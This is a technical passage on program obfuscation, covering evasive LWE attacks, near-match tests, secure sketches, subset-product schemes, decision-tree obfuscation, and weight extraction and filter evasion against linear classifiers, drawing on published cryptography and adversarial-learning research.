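Wee and Tsabary proposed evasive LWE independently in 2022, and the assumption has nothing to do with evasive functions. It concerns an attacker who has noisy LWE values BS + E for a random matrix B, a secret matrix S and small errors E. The attacker also has a matrix D with small entries such that D·B = P, for some other matrix P. Multiplying the noisy values by D gives

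D(BS + E) = PS + DE,

which are noisy values for P. Evasive LWE states that the attacker can do nothing better with D. More precisely, if BS + E and PS + E′ look random together, where E′ is a fresh error, then BS + E still looks random to someone who has D. Earlier attacks on lattice-based obfuscators collected exact equations between small secret values and solved them. Requiring PS + E′ to look random was meant to rule out such attacks.

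The difference between E′ and DE matters because the error DE depends on D, which the attacker knows. Agrawal, Modi and colleagues exploit this in *Evasive LWE* with a modulus q that is a multiple of a prime p, and a matrix P whose entries are all multiples of p. Suppose p = 101 and q = 101 × 103 = 10,403, and let one entry of PS be 47 × 101 = 4,747. If the corresponding entry of DE is 6, the attacker sees 4,753, divides by 101 and gets the exact error, 6, as the remainder. With enough such errors, the attacker can solve linear equations for E and recognise that the values are not random. The assumption's condition can still hold if E′ is much larger than p. For example, an error of 3,000 would give 7,747, and its remainder of 71 reveals nothing about the original entry.

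The published version, *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* (Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, 2025), describes these parameters as unnatural, and an owner could avoid them by never letting E′ exceed DE. But the paper also gives counterexamples, using specially designed secrets and side information, to the versions of evasive LWE behind both obfuscators for pseudorandom outputs, one by Branco and colleagues and a concurrent one by Agrawal, Kumari and Yamada. *A Note on Obfuscation-based Attacks on Private-coin Evasive LWE* (Huang, Hung and Yamada, 2025) shows that a well-known attack from 2022 did not work as described, and repairs it. The original attack needed an ideal obfuscator, while the repaired one needs only LWE and a kind of witness encryption that also hides the puzzle.

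Branco and colleagues had already shown that their theorem could not hold for every pseudorandom function, using a technique from Goldwasser and Kalai's proof. The auxiliary input is a witness encryption of a bit, which can be decrypted with any short program that produces a given large part of the table of f_K. A random table has no such program, so the encryption hides the bit and the condition on the outputs holds. But the obfuscated program is such a program, so anyone who has it can decrypt the bit. A more involved version of the attack puts the ciphertext into the table itself and needs no auxiliary input. Evasive LWE as Branco and colleagues state it would imply an obfuscator for all these functions, so the assumption must be false in that form. They advise "maximum caution" in using the stronger versions of their obfuscator.

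Agrawal and colleagues conclude that evasive LWE is too general as stated. Their counterexamples depend on maliciously chosen matrices, errors or side information, while honest parties make these choices in real schemes. They propose restrictions on the assumption, and conjecture that the restricted version holds and that the affected constructions can be recovered under it. Agrawal, Kumari and Yamada refined their assumption to avoid the published attacks. Branco and colleagues conjecture that their obfuscator can still work for puncturable pseudorandom functions, where the owner can give out a key that works on all inputs but one. The evidence for these repairs is that no attacks on them are known, which is much weaker than a proof from LWE.

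The weakest notion that Branco and colleagues define avoids the impossibility result. It requires only that the obfuscated code for two keys looks the same when both keys produce exactly the same pseudorandom function. Any iO scheme provides this, and Jain, Lin and Sahai have built iO from well-studied assumptions. Some of those assumptions concern group problems that a quantum computer could solve, so Branco and colleagues looked for a construction based on lattices alone. They show that this weak notion and LWE together are enough to build FHE without a circular-security assumption, and that adding standard assumptions about bilinear maps gives iO for all circuits.

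## Near-match tests and decision trees that rarely accept

A near-match test accepts every input that differs from a secret string in at most r positions, where r is the test's radius. Fingerprint and iris readers need such tests because two scans of the same finger or eye rarely give identical bits. Near-match tests and decision trees resemble trained classifiers more than password checks do, because they accept whole regions of similar inputs. The security proofs cover them only when these regions are too small and too well hidden to find by guessing.

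### How often a random input passes

The accepted strings form a ball of radius r around the secret string x. Exactly C(n, k) of the n-bit strings differ from x in k positions, so the ball contains C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, r) strings. For 256-bit strings and a radius of 32, the ball contains about 2^136 of the 2^256 strings, so a random input is accepted with probability about 2^-120. The usual entropy bound, which is easier to calculate, gives an upper bound of about 2^-117. If x is uniformly random, any input fixed in advance has the same chance of being accepted, so the class is evasive.

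The chance rises quickly with the radius. About one random string in 26,000 passes at a radius of 96, and more than half pass at 128. Zobernig (2020) proves in *Mathematical Aspects of Program Obfuscation* that the chance is at most 2^-λ if r is at most n/2 − √(nλ ln 2). This bound is conservative. For 1,024-bit strings and λ = 128, it allows a radius of 210, while an exact count allows about 305.

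Anyone who finds an accepted input can recover the whole secret x by running the program. They flip the bits of the accepted input one after another until the program rejects, then undo the last flip. The resulting string differs from x in exactly r positions. They then flip each bit of this string on its own, and the program accepts if that bit was wrong and rejects if it was right. For 256-bit strings, this takes at most 512 runs.

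### Correcting errors with a sketch

Storing a hash of x does not work for near-match tests, because a single wrong bit changes the whole hash and the 2^136 strings near an input are too many to hash. Lynn and colleagues left near-match tests as an open problem for this reason. The program first has to correct the input, using some published information about x.

A secure sketch of a string x is public data that lets anyone with a string close to x recover x exactly, while x stays hard to guess for everyone else. Formally, if x has at least t bits of min-entropy, at least t′ bits must remain once the sketch is public. The difference t − t′ is the entropy loss.

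Error-correcting codes provide sketches. For a 7-bit secret, the owner can number the positions from 1 to 7, write the positions that hold a 1 in binary, and add them bit by bit modulo 2. The secret 1011000 has 1s at positions 1, 3 and 4, and 001 + 011 + 100 = 110, so the owner publishes 110. A user with the string 1011010 does the same with positions 1, 3, 4 and 6 and gets 000. The two results differ by 110, which is 6 in binary, so the user flips the sixth bit and has the secret. The sketch corrects any single error, but it reveals three of the seven bits of entropy in a uniformly random secret.

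A near-match program can contain a sketch of x and an obfuscated point function for x. It uses the sketch to correct the input, then checks the result with the point function.

A sketch that corrects 32 errors in a uniformly random 256-bit string has to remove about 136 bits of entropy, because a user's string could have any of about 2^136 error patterns. At most 120 bits remain, and codes with fast decoders usually leave fewer. Among the widely used BCH codes of length 255, correcting at least 32 errors takes at least 208 check bits, which leaves at most 47 bits of entropy. An attacker could list all 2^47 strings that fit the sketch and try each one on the point function, whereas someone with a sealed box would need about 2^120 guesses.

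Even if enough entropy remains, an ordinary sketch always reveals the same facts about x. The 7-bit sketch, for example, reveals whether positions 4 to 7 contain an odd number of 1s. *Correcting Errors Without Leaking Partial Information* (Dodis and Smith, 2005) points out that such a fact about a biometric reading might expose sensitive information, such as a person's age.

They solve this by drawing the code at random from a large family and publishing the choice together with the check bits. Each check bit is the parity of x on some set of positions. If no particular set is likely to appear among the checks or their sums, the published data looks almost uniformly random for every distribution of x with enough min-entropy. It therefore hides every function of x, even from an attacker with unlimited computing time.

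Suppose x has 1,000 bits and 900 bits of min-entropy, and the owner publishes 700 parity checks of x from a random linear code. The attacker's advantage in predicting any function of x is then below 2^-95, and at least 200 bits of min-entropy remain. Such a code can typically correct about 94 errors, but nobody knows a fast way to correct them. Dodis and Smith therefore start from a single algebraic code with a fast decoder and symbols of several bits. They multiply each symbol position by its own random non-zero number and then write the symbols as bits. This changes the parity checks but not the number of wrong symbols, so the decoder still works. If the entropy of x is a fixed fraction of its length, their sketches correct a fixed fraction of errors, and the leakage shrinks exponentially with the length of x.

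This construction gave the first obfuscation of near-match tests for secrets with high entropy. High entropy is essential because an attacker who knows that x is one of two strings differing in a few bits can start from one of them and use the sketch to find x. Since the guarantee holds even against attackers with unlimited computing time, the published data has to fit many possible secrets, so the program also accepts some inputs far from x.

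### Hiding the sketch inside a program

Wichs and Zirdelis build private sketches by hiding an ordinary sketch inside an obfuscated compute-and-compare program. For a near-match test, the function f corrects its input with the sketch, and the target is x. By the definition of a sketch, x keeps some min-entropy given the sketch, which is the unpredictability the theorem requires.

The proof relies only on the entropy that remains for someone who knows the sketch. In the BCH example this is 47 bits, even though an attacker who can only run the obfuscated program has about a 2^-120 chance of success per guess. The LWE construction also requires very large matrices.

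### A product of small primes

Zobernig describes a scheme, based on work with Steven Galbraith, that hides the secret string x in a product of small primes and needs about a kilobyte.

1. Assign a different small prime to each of the n positions.
2. Choose a prime q that is more than twice the product of any r of these primes.
3. Multiply the primes of the positions where x has a 1, and publish the remainder X modulo q together with q and the list of primes.
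4. Publish an obfuscated point function for x as well.

To test an input y, a user computes Y from y in the same way and divides X by Y modulo q. The primes for positions where x and y agree cancel, leaving N/D modulo q. Here N is the product of the primes where only x has a 1, and D is the product of the primes where only y has a 1. If x and y differ in at most r positions, N and D are small enough for the user to recover.

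In a toy example, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and r = 2. The largest product of two of them is 143, so q = 347 is large enough. For x = 101101, the product is 2 × 5 × 7 × 13 = 910, and the owner publishes X = 910 mod 347 = 216. A user with y = 111001 gets 2 × 3 × 5 × 13 = 390, which is 43 modulo 347. Dividing 216 by 43 modulo 347 gives 118.

The user now looks for a small number D such that D and 118 × D modulo 347 are both products of listed primes. The candidates for D are the denominators of the simple fractions that best approximate 118/347. Its continued fraction gives these, starting with 0/1, 1/2 and 1/3. Denominators 1 and 2 fail because they give 118 = 2 × 59 and 236 = 2 × 2 × 59, and 59 isn't on the list. Denominator 3 gives 354, which is 7 modulo 347. So D = 3 and N = 7, and y is wrong in the second and fourth positions, which correspond to the primes 3 and 7. Flipping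 those bits gives 101101.

This works in general because the quotient E satisfies ED − sq = N for some whole number s, so the fractions E/q and s/D differ by N/(qD). If ND is less than q/2, the difference is below 1/(2D²), and by a classical theorem every fraction this close to E/q appears in its continued fraction. The list of candidates is short and quick to test against the known primes.

The point function catches wrong inputs that happen to produce a valid-looking quotient. Zobernig estimates that for 512-bit strings, such inputs should not occur if the radius is above 134, so the point function is then unnecessary. For smaller radii, the point function has to stay secure against an attacker who also has X, which is auxiliary input that depends on the secret. Zobernig uses a hash for the point function and treats the hash as a random oracle.

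Zobernig tested the scheme on a desktop computer with 511-bit strings and a radius of 85, for which a random input passes with probability below 2^-180. Obfuscating a string took 52 milliseconds, and checking an input took 14. Another group's lattice-based program for 24-bit strings with a radius of 3 took up 213 GB, and its users need the owner's help for every input. About one random string in 7,200 passes that test, so an attacker could soon find one by guessing.

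The same method works for conjunctions if fewer than half of the positions are wildcards. The owner gives each position's prime an exponent of 1 if the bit is fixed to 1, −1 if it is fixed to 0, and 0 if it is a wildcard. In the quotient, a wildcard leaves its prime to the first power and a wrong fixed bit leaves its prime squared, so decoding usually fails on inputs that do not match. The obfuscated program is far smaller than those produced by lattice-based conjunction obfuscators, but the method supports fewer wildcards than the polynomial scheme.

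### How hard subset products are

The security proof uses the decisional modular subset product assumption, which is that X looks like a random number modulo q to anyone who has the primes and q, whenever the distribution of x makes the near-match test evasive. Under this assumption, the obfuscator satisfies distributional VBB security. Input hiding follows from a related assumption, that nobody can compute x from X, when the radius is large enough to rule out accidental matches. In that case, anyone who found an accepted input could use it to recover x.

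X does reveal one parity of x, because X is a square modulo q exactly when x has an even number of 1s at the positions whose primes are not squares. Zobernig argues that this does not violate the definition, because the obfuscator picks the primes at random, so an attacker cannot use the parity to compute a fact about x that was chosen in advance. The owner also chooses q so that (q − 1)/2 is prime, because small factors of q − 1 other than 2 would reveal further equations about x.

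For a small radius, the difficulty of computing x from X follows from the difficulty of discrete logarithms. Someone with a fast method for writing numbers modulo q as products of distinct listed primes could use it to compute discrete logarithms to the base g. They would raise g to a random power a and factor the result this way. Each factorisation gives a linear equation relating a to the logarithms of the listed primes. About n such equations determine all of these logarithms, and one more factorisation gives the desired logarithm.

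This argument needs q to be at most 2^n, so that almost every number has such a factorisation. Zobernig checked numerically that the products then spread evenly over the numbers modulo q, but has not proved it. The bound on q limits the radius to about 44 for 512-bit strings and 80 for 1,024-bit strings. For larger radii, the scheme relies on the new assumption alone.

An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms modulo q can also turn the product into a sum. The task is then to find which of n known numbers add up to a given total. Zobernig cites an algorithm by Becker and colleagues that does this in about 2^(0.291n) steps. For 256-bit strings with a radius of 32, q has about 335 bits, and researchers have computed discrete logarithms modulo primes more than twice as long. Finding the numbers then takes about 2^75 steps and memory for about 2^66 entries.

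That is still a huge computation, but it is far smaller than the 2^120 guesses needed with the sealed box. It also contradicts Zobernig's conjecture that breaking the assumption takes about 2^120 steps at these parameters. Longer strings avoid the problem. With 512 bits and a radius of 128, the algorithm needs about 2^149 steps, which is more than the roughly 2^101 tries needed to guess an accepted input.

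Galbraith and Li (2020), in *Big Subset and Small Superset Obfuscation*, later use the same problem to obfuscate the big-subset and small-superset tests from earlier sections, and prove both VBB security and input hiding. The thesis *Algebraic Membership Obfuscation* proposes versions of the subset product problem with random errors. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can turn one of these versions into a problem similar to LWE, and the thesis conjectures that all the versions resist quantum computers.

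### Biometric templates

The figure of 2^-120 assumes that all 256 bits of the secret are random and independent, but the bits of a biometric template, the stored string that represents a finger or an eye, are neither. In *Fuzzy Extractors*, Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2006) designed methods for turning such data into cryptographic keys because biometric readings are not exactly repeatable or uniformly distributed.

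Suppose each bit of a template is independently 1 with probability 90%. The template has about 120 bits of Shannon entropy, but it contains only about 26 zeros on average. The string 111…1 therefore lies within distance 32 of it about 92% of the time, so an attacker who guesses that string first would usually succeed.

Dependence between bits causes the same problem. Suppose the 256 bits consist of 64 independent random bits, each repeated four times, as could happen if neighbouring pixels look alike. An attacker who knows this guesses 64 bits and repeats each one four times. The guess passes if at most 8 of the 64 bits are wrong, which happens about once in 3.6 billion tries. An ordinary computer can make that many guesses in about an hour if each check takes a microsecond.

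High min-entropy is therefore not enough. The relevant measure is what Zobernig calls Hamming ball min-entropy, which is based on the probability that the best single guess lands within distance r of x. In the example with repeated bits, the template has 64 bits of min-entropy but at most about 32 bits of Hamming ball min-entropy.

The rate at which a biometric system confuses different people sets an upper limit on this measure. If the templates of two random people match once in a million comparisons, some fixed template matches at least one person in a million, so the Hamming ball min-entropy is at most 20 bits, whatever the length of the template. An attacker with a large collection of other people's templates could try them all. Zobernig's theorems require high Hamming ball min-entropy, and an owner would have to establish this for their biometric system.

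Sketches need even more entropy. A sketch with 208 check bits gives no guarantee for a template with 208 or fewer bits of min-entropy. Zobernig also warns that sketch-based methods are not secure in general if someone enrols the same finger, or two similar readings of it, with several services.

Two parties who can communicate do not need these assumptions. *Assumption-Free Fuzzy PSI via Predicate Encryption* (Blass and Noubir, 2026) presents a protocol that lets them find all pairs of strings, one from each party's set, that lie within a given distance, whatever the distribution of the strings. Both parties take part in the comparison, so either can refuse to continue after too many attempts. The protocol expresses the distance as an inner product. If we write each 0 as −1, the inner product of two n-bit strings that differ in d positions is n − 2d, so a near-match test is also a linear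 threshold rule.

### Decision trees as sets of boxes

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on its features, such as whether a payment is larger than 500 dollars. Each result determines the next test, until the input reaches a leaf with a label. Companies use trees for tasks such as fraud detection and credit scoring.

Every path from the first question to a leaf is a set of interval tests. Suppose one path flags a payment if the amount is above 500, the hour is before 5, and the amount is at most 900. The two tests on the amount combine into one interval, so the path accepts payments of 501 to 900 dollars made between midnight and 4:59. The inputs a path accepts form a rectangle when there are two features and a box when there are more. The tree accepts the union of the boxes for its accepting leaves.

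Banerjee, Galbraith and Russello (2023) designed a VBB obfuscator for binary decision trees, using an encoder that hides the parameters of interval tests. Earlier systems for private classification kept the model on a server and compared encrypted inputs with it, which requires interaction and computationally intensive cryptography. They also did not stop users from reconstructing the model from its answers. The new obfuscator needs no interaction and uses only fast hash functions. To prevent reconstruction, Banerjee and colleagues restrict it to evasive trees.

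A simple method, shown here only as an illustration, splits an interval into blocks of numbers that share the same first bits. In 4-bit binary, the numbers from 5 to 12 split into 0101, 011∗, 10∗∗ and 1100. The owner publishes a hash of each block's fixed bits. A user with the number 9, or 1001, hashes 1001, 100∗, 10∗∗ and 1∗∗∗, and finds the third hash on the published list.

The owner hashes one block from each interval together, for every combination of blocks, because hashing each interval separately would let an attacker find the intervals one at a time, like the five passwords in the first section. If a path tests three 64-bit features, each with an interval of about a million numbers, each interval splits into at most about 40 blocks. That gives at most about 64,000 combinations, or 2 MB of hashes. A path with ten such features could need 10^16 hashes, so this simple method only works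 for short paths.

If the tree is evasive, the random-oracle proof for stored passwords also works here, because every published hash belongs to a combination of blocks that contains only accepted inputs. An attacker who never guesses an accepted input sees only random-looking strings. In the example, each interval covers about 2^20 of the 2^64 possible values, so if the intervals are placed at random, a guess has a probability of about 2^-132 of falling in all three.

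Banerjee and colleagues also analyse their construction in the random oracle model, and their VBB guarantee likewise covers only evasive trees, those whose accepted inputs an attacker cannot find.

### Trees that people train

If a tree accepts 5% of all inputs, which is not unusual for a classifier, an attacker who tries 100 random inputs finds an accepted one more than 99% of the time. As with the digit recogniser built from conjunctions, the attacker can then find the sides of the box containing that input by changing one feature at a time. With repeated halving, this takes at most 1,920 queries for 30 features stored as 32-bit numbers, provided that no other accepting box adjoins this one. The attacker can find the other boxes by trying more random inputs, and a box that covers one input in a thousand takes about a thousand tries. Obfuscation cannot prevent this, because the attacker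 uses only the tree's answers.

Rarer labels add little protection. If a tree flags one payment in 10,000 as fraudulent, an attacker with a collection of ordinary payment records needs about 10,000 queries to find a flagged one. A tree that detects a disease affecting one person in a million gives about 20 bits of protection against someone who can produce realistic patient records. A tree that sorts inputs into several common classes is never evasive, because it gives an informative answer to every input.

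The thresholds also have to be hard to guess. Someone who knows what a tree is for, or has data like its training data, can often predict which inputs it accepts. A tree that approves loans probably accepts applicants with high incomes and little debt, and anyone can make up such an applicant.

An evasive tree would have to test many features with narrow intervals in unpredictable places. For example, a tree could recognise one particular machine from twelve calibration readings. Suppose each reading is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, independently of the others, and the tree accepts a range of ten numbers for each. A guess then passes with probability 100^-12, or about 2^-80. Such a tree resembles a near-match test because it recognises one secret object and tolerates small errors in the readings.

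## Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. A bank might use one to approve loans, with positive weights for income and savings and a negative weight for debt. The inputs whose sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane, which is why textbooks describe the classifier as a hyperplane separating two classes. The obfuscated hyperplane tests of Canetti and colleagues check only whether an input lies on a hyperplane, not which side it is on, so they don't compute a linear classifier.

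A hyperplane test only detects whether an inner product is 0 modulo a prime p. Numbers modulo p have no sign, because −3 and p − 3 are the same number. In the earlier toy group with g = 2 and p = 11, an inner product of 3 gives the element 8 and −3 gives the element 3. The test rejects both, and neither element shows which side of the hyperplane the input is on.

An obfuscator for classifiers would therefore need a different construction. But it could not hide the weights of most linear classifiers, because anyone who can run such a classifier can work them out.

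### Recovering the weights from scores

Many classifiers return a score along with the label. Logistic regression, a common example, computes s = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + β, where β is a constant, and returns the probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A user can recover s from P, since s = ln(P/(1 − P)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the d weights and β, and d + 1 suitable queries determine them all.

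Suppose the hidden weights are 2 and −3 and β is 1. The classifier returns about 0.731 on the input (0, 0), 0.953 on (1, 0) and 0.119 on (0, 1). Inverting the sigmoid gives 1, 3 and −2. The first value is β, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 3 − 1 = 2 and −2 − 1 = −3.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regression models trained on public data by querying them 41 times on average and 113 times at most. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on every input they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At the prices Google then charged, the attack cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of weights, so training a model on more data does not make it harder to copy.

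Amazon's service sorted each numeric feature into bins before applying the weights, which made the attack slightly harder. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bins by changing one feature at a time and watching for jumps in the output. They copied their own income-prediction model with 1,485 queries, which took about two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents.

These attacks targeted remote services, which can charge for queries or limit them. As with password checks, a downloaded program can do neither.

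### Recovering the weights from labels

Lowd and Meek (2005) had already shown in *Adversarial Learning* how to recover the weights when the owner returns only the label. They were studying spammers who want to get messages past a filter. Their method needs one accepted and one rejected input to start.

1. Change the features of the accepted input, one at a time, to the values in the rejected input. The feature whose change flips the label has a non-zero weight. Treat the size of this weight as 1, since multiplying all weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes nothing.
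2. Find the value of this feature at which the label flips by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Then move the feature a distance of 1 past that value.
3. For every other feature, use halving to find how far it has to move to flip the label back. If it has to move a distance t, its weight has size 1/t.

For example, the rule 2x₁ − 3x₂ > −1 has the same boundary as the logistic regression above. With x₂ = 0, the label flips at x₁ = −0.5. The attacker then moves 1 past the boundary, to (0.5, 0), and raises x₂ until the label flips back at x₂ = 2/3. An increase of 2/3 in x₂ therefore cancels an increase of 1 in x₁, so the second weight is −1.5 times the first.

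Thirty halvings shrink an interval to a billionth of its length, so attacking a classifier with 1,000 features takes about 30,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on their own models and needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as with scores. Another method needs fewer queries. It trains a copy, queries the original on the inputs where the copy is least certain, and retrains the copy on the answers. With 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on more than 99% of tested inputs.

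A counting argument in *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) shows that no method can learn the classifier with many fewer than 30,000 queries. Each label is a single bit, so k labels can distinguish at most 2^k classifiers. If the boundary passes through the origin and the inputs follow a normal distribution, two classifiers disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors. For 1,000 features and an error rate of one in a billion, counting the classifiers that differ noticeably from one another gives a minimum of roughly 27,000 queries.

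These 30,000 runs are far too few to protect the weights. An ordinary computer evaluates a classifier of this size in about a microsecond. Even if obfuscation slowed each run to one second, they would all take a little over eight hours.

Lowd and Meek also point out that a precise enough search recovers the weights exactly if they have a limited number of digits. The class is then learnable from queries, like the linear functions modulo 2 in the first section, so VBB security is trivial. Publishing the weights in plain text, scaled so that the first non-zero one has absolute value 1, meets the definition perfectly.

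This argument assumes the attacker can use inputs with as many digits as the search needs. Exact recovery becomes much harder if inputs can only be whole numbers from 0 to k − 1 and the weights are unrestricted. Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty (2014), in *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries*, cite a lower bound by Shevchenko and Zolotykh on the number of queries, which grows like (log k)^(n−2), where n is the number of features. An exact copy has to be right even on inputs that lie almost on the boundary, but an attacker who tolerates a few errors there can still use the halving method.

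### Classifiers that explain their decisions

Some model owners reveal more than a label or a score. A bank that refuses a loan may tell the applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval, such as $2,000 less debt. Researchers call this changed input a counterfactual. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) work out how many counterfactuals an attacker needs to recover a linear classifier.

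If "smallest" refers to straight-line distance, the attacker needs only one counterfactual. The line from the input to the nearest point on the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, so the difference between the two points is proportional to the weights. In the example, the input (3, −2) has the counterfactual (1, 1). Their difference, (−2, 3), gives weights in the ratio 2 to −3, and the boundary passes through (1, 1), so it is the line 2x₁ − 3x₂ = −1. The label of (3, −2) shows which class is on each side.

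The attacker learns less per query under other distances. If the bank measures distance by adding up the sizes of all changes, there is always a closest counterfactual that changes only the feature with the largest weight. For the input (3, −2), this counterfactual is (3, 7/3). It gives the attacker one point on the boundary, and Otto and colleagues show that d + 1 such queries are enough. A bank might add a safety margin so that a small error in the applicant's data doesn't undo the approval. An attacker who knows the size of the margin then also needs one label query per counterfactual, which doubles the total number of queries.

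People who cannot choose inputs can still learn about the classifier from its past decisions. Suppose the bank approves an applicant with an income of 60,000 and a debt of 10,000 and rejects one with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 20,000. If the classifier uses only these two features, it must also reject an income of 40,000 with a debt of 30,000, because that point lies further along the line from the approved applicant through the rejected one. Otto and colleagues give a linear program that finds every input whose label follows from a given set of decisions.

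They note that banking regulation favors linear models because people can interpret them. So the owners most likely to use a linear classifier are often the ones who must explain its decisions.

### Hiding the weights in exponents

An owner might still try to hide the weights with the group-based scheme for hyperplanes, by publishing g^w₁, …, g^w_d for a secret g. Many models store each weight in only 8 bits, which allows 256 possible values. As shown in the section on hyperplanes, an attacker can use queries to find entries this small one at a time if the first entry is 1. Without a known entry, an attacker can still find the ratio of any two weights with at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 queries. For example, if the weights are 6 and 4, the input (2, −3) passes because 6 × 2 − 4 × 3 = 0, which shows that their ratio is 3 to 2.

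Someone with the code can work faster. For each weight, they list the first 255 powers of the published element, then look for elements that appear on two lists. For 1,000 weights, this takes about 255,000 multiplications, which a computer can do in seconds. A user of a sealed box would need up to 65 million queries to run the same tests one at a time.

The VBB definition counts both as efficient. The simulator can therefore make the 65 million queries, recover the weights up to a common factor, obfuscate them itself and run the attacker on the result. The common factor doesn't matter because g is random. So the scheme satisfies the VBB definition for 8-bit weights in any dimension, without any assumption about the group. It still protects nothing, because the attacker can recover the weights using only linear tests.

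With 32-bit weights, the gap between having the code and only making queries is larger. Finding a ratio could take 2^64 queries to a sealed box, but someone with the code needs only about 2^33 multiplications, which one computer can do in about a day. This gap doesn't violate the definition either, because it is only quadratic.

The scheme also doesn't classify inputs by itself, but the owner could fix this by publishing g. With 1,000 features, and weights and inputs that are whole numbers from 0 to 255, the sum is at most about 65 million, so a user could find it by looking up the computed element in a table of powers of g. But the user would then have the exact score for any input, and the score for an input with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere is wᵢ.

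### Password checks as linear classifiers

The halving method relies on inputs that can change by tiny amounts. Real-valued inputs can also be very large, which is another weakness. If the first weight is positive, the classifier accepts any input whose first feature is large enough. An attacker can therefore find an accepted input by raising and lowering each feature in turn, which takes at most 2d tries for d features if the values are large enough. A linear classifier on unbounded inputs is therefore never evasive.

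Neither weakness exists if every input is 0 or 1. Point functions, conjunctions and near-match tests on bits are linear classifiers.

| Class | Secret | Accepts when |
|---|---|---|
| Point function | 1011 | x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 3 |
| Conjunction | 1∗0 | x₁ − x₃ ≥ 1 |
| Near-match test with radius 1 | 1011 | x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2 |

The weight is 1 where the secret has a 1, −1 where it has a 0, and 0 where it has a wildcard. The sum is largest when every fixed bit is right, and this maximum is the number of 1s in the secret. Each wrong bit lowers the sum by 1. A point function and a conjunction therefore require the maximum, while a near-match test with radius r accepts sums up to r below it. Conversely, every rule on bits with weights of −1, 0 and 1 is a near-match test on the positions with non-zero weights.

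Some linear classifiers have provable obfuscators, namely those that almost never output 1, such as a random 128-bit password check. Lynn and colleagues listed circuits with one layer of threshold gates among the classes that anyone can learn from queries. That cannot be true of all threshold gates on bits, because a password check is a single threshold gate.

Larger weights also work, as long as only their signs are secret. For example, with the rule 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3, the owner publishes the sizes 3, 2 and 1, and a user repeats each input bit that many times, so 100 becomes 111000. The secret string is 111001, and the rule accepts exactly when the two strings differ in at most one position. The input 100 passes with a sum of 3, while 111 fails with a sum of 2 because its expanded string differs from the secret in both copies of x₂. The owner can therefore use a near-match obfuscator, but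 only if the longer test is still evasive. It may not be, because attackers can submit strings whose copies disagree, and the repeated bits add no entropy to the secret.

Hiding any of these rules depends on keeping the signs of its weights secret. An attacker who knows every sign can set each bit to its favorable value, and the classifier will accept the resulting input if it accepts any input. In a trained classifier the signs are usually easy to guess, just as anyone can guess which applicants a loan-approving tree accepts.

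### Learning threshold rules on bits

Once an attacker knows the signs of the weights, they can swap 0 and 1 in the positions with negative weights, which makes all weights nonnegative. Abasi and colleagues compare learning such a rule to weighing objects on a scale that shows only whether the total exceeds an unknown limit.

An attacker can learn a linear classifier on n bits with about 2n queries if all its weights are 0 or 1. Suppose a rule on six bits accepts when at least two of positions 1, 3, 4 and 6 hold a 1. The attacker starts with 111111 and turns off the bits one at a time, undoing the change whenever the rule rejects. This ends with 000101, so positions 4 and 6 both count and the threshold is two. The attacker then tries each other position in place of position 4. The rule accepts only for positions 1 and 3, so the attacker knows the whole rule after 11 queries. *Exact Learning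 from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), a survey, credits Hegedüs with proving that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to n.

Exact learning takes more queries when the weights are larger. For whole-number weights from 0 to t, Abasi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the rule exactly with n^O(t) queries, improving on an earlier bound of n^O(t⁵). Its running time is proportional to the number of queries. Abboud and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of n^Ω(t), so the exponent has to grow with t. A checklist that gives 0, 1 or 2 points per symptom is therefore learnable in polynomial time, but exact learning is infeasible in the worst case for 8-bit weights.

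Negative weights in unknown positions make a classifier exponentially hard to learn from queries, even when the weights are small. For weights of −1, 0 and 1, the survey gives a lower bound proportional to 2^n/√n queries, also due to Abboud and colleagues, so trying all 2^n inputs is close to the best strategy. Learning is this hard because the class includes password checks, where each failed guess rules out only one password.

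Lowd and Meek found a further obstacle on bits. An attacker might want to know whether some feature ever affects the label, and they proved that this question is NP-complete. Consider the rule

14x₁ + 23x₂ + 31x₃ + 47x₄ + ½x₅ > 54.

The last feature matters only if some of the other four weights add up to 54. Here 23 + 31 does, so x₅ decides the label exactly when x₂ and x₃ are 1 and x₁ and x₄ are 0. With hundreds of weights, finding such a combination is the subset sum problem, for which no efficient general algorithm is known, so it is hard to tell whether the feature matters even for someone who can read the weights.

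But spammers don't need to know all the weights, only how to get a message past the filter with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts with a legitimate email and gradually makes it more like the spam message. At each step, it removes one of the remaining differences, or replaces two of them with a single new one, if the filter still lets the message through. They prove that the result has at most twice the minimum number of changed words.

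Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The disguised message had at most 17% more changes than the minimum in the typical run and 50% more in the worst run. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 for the easier filter with a list of 1,000 random words to 261,000 for the harder filter with a list of 23,000 words. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the label, which made up 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could usually avoid this failure by starting with a different pair of emails.

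### Between the learnable and the evasive rules

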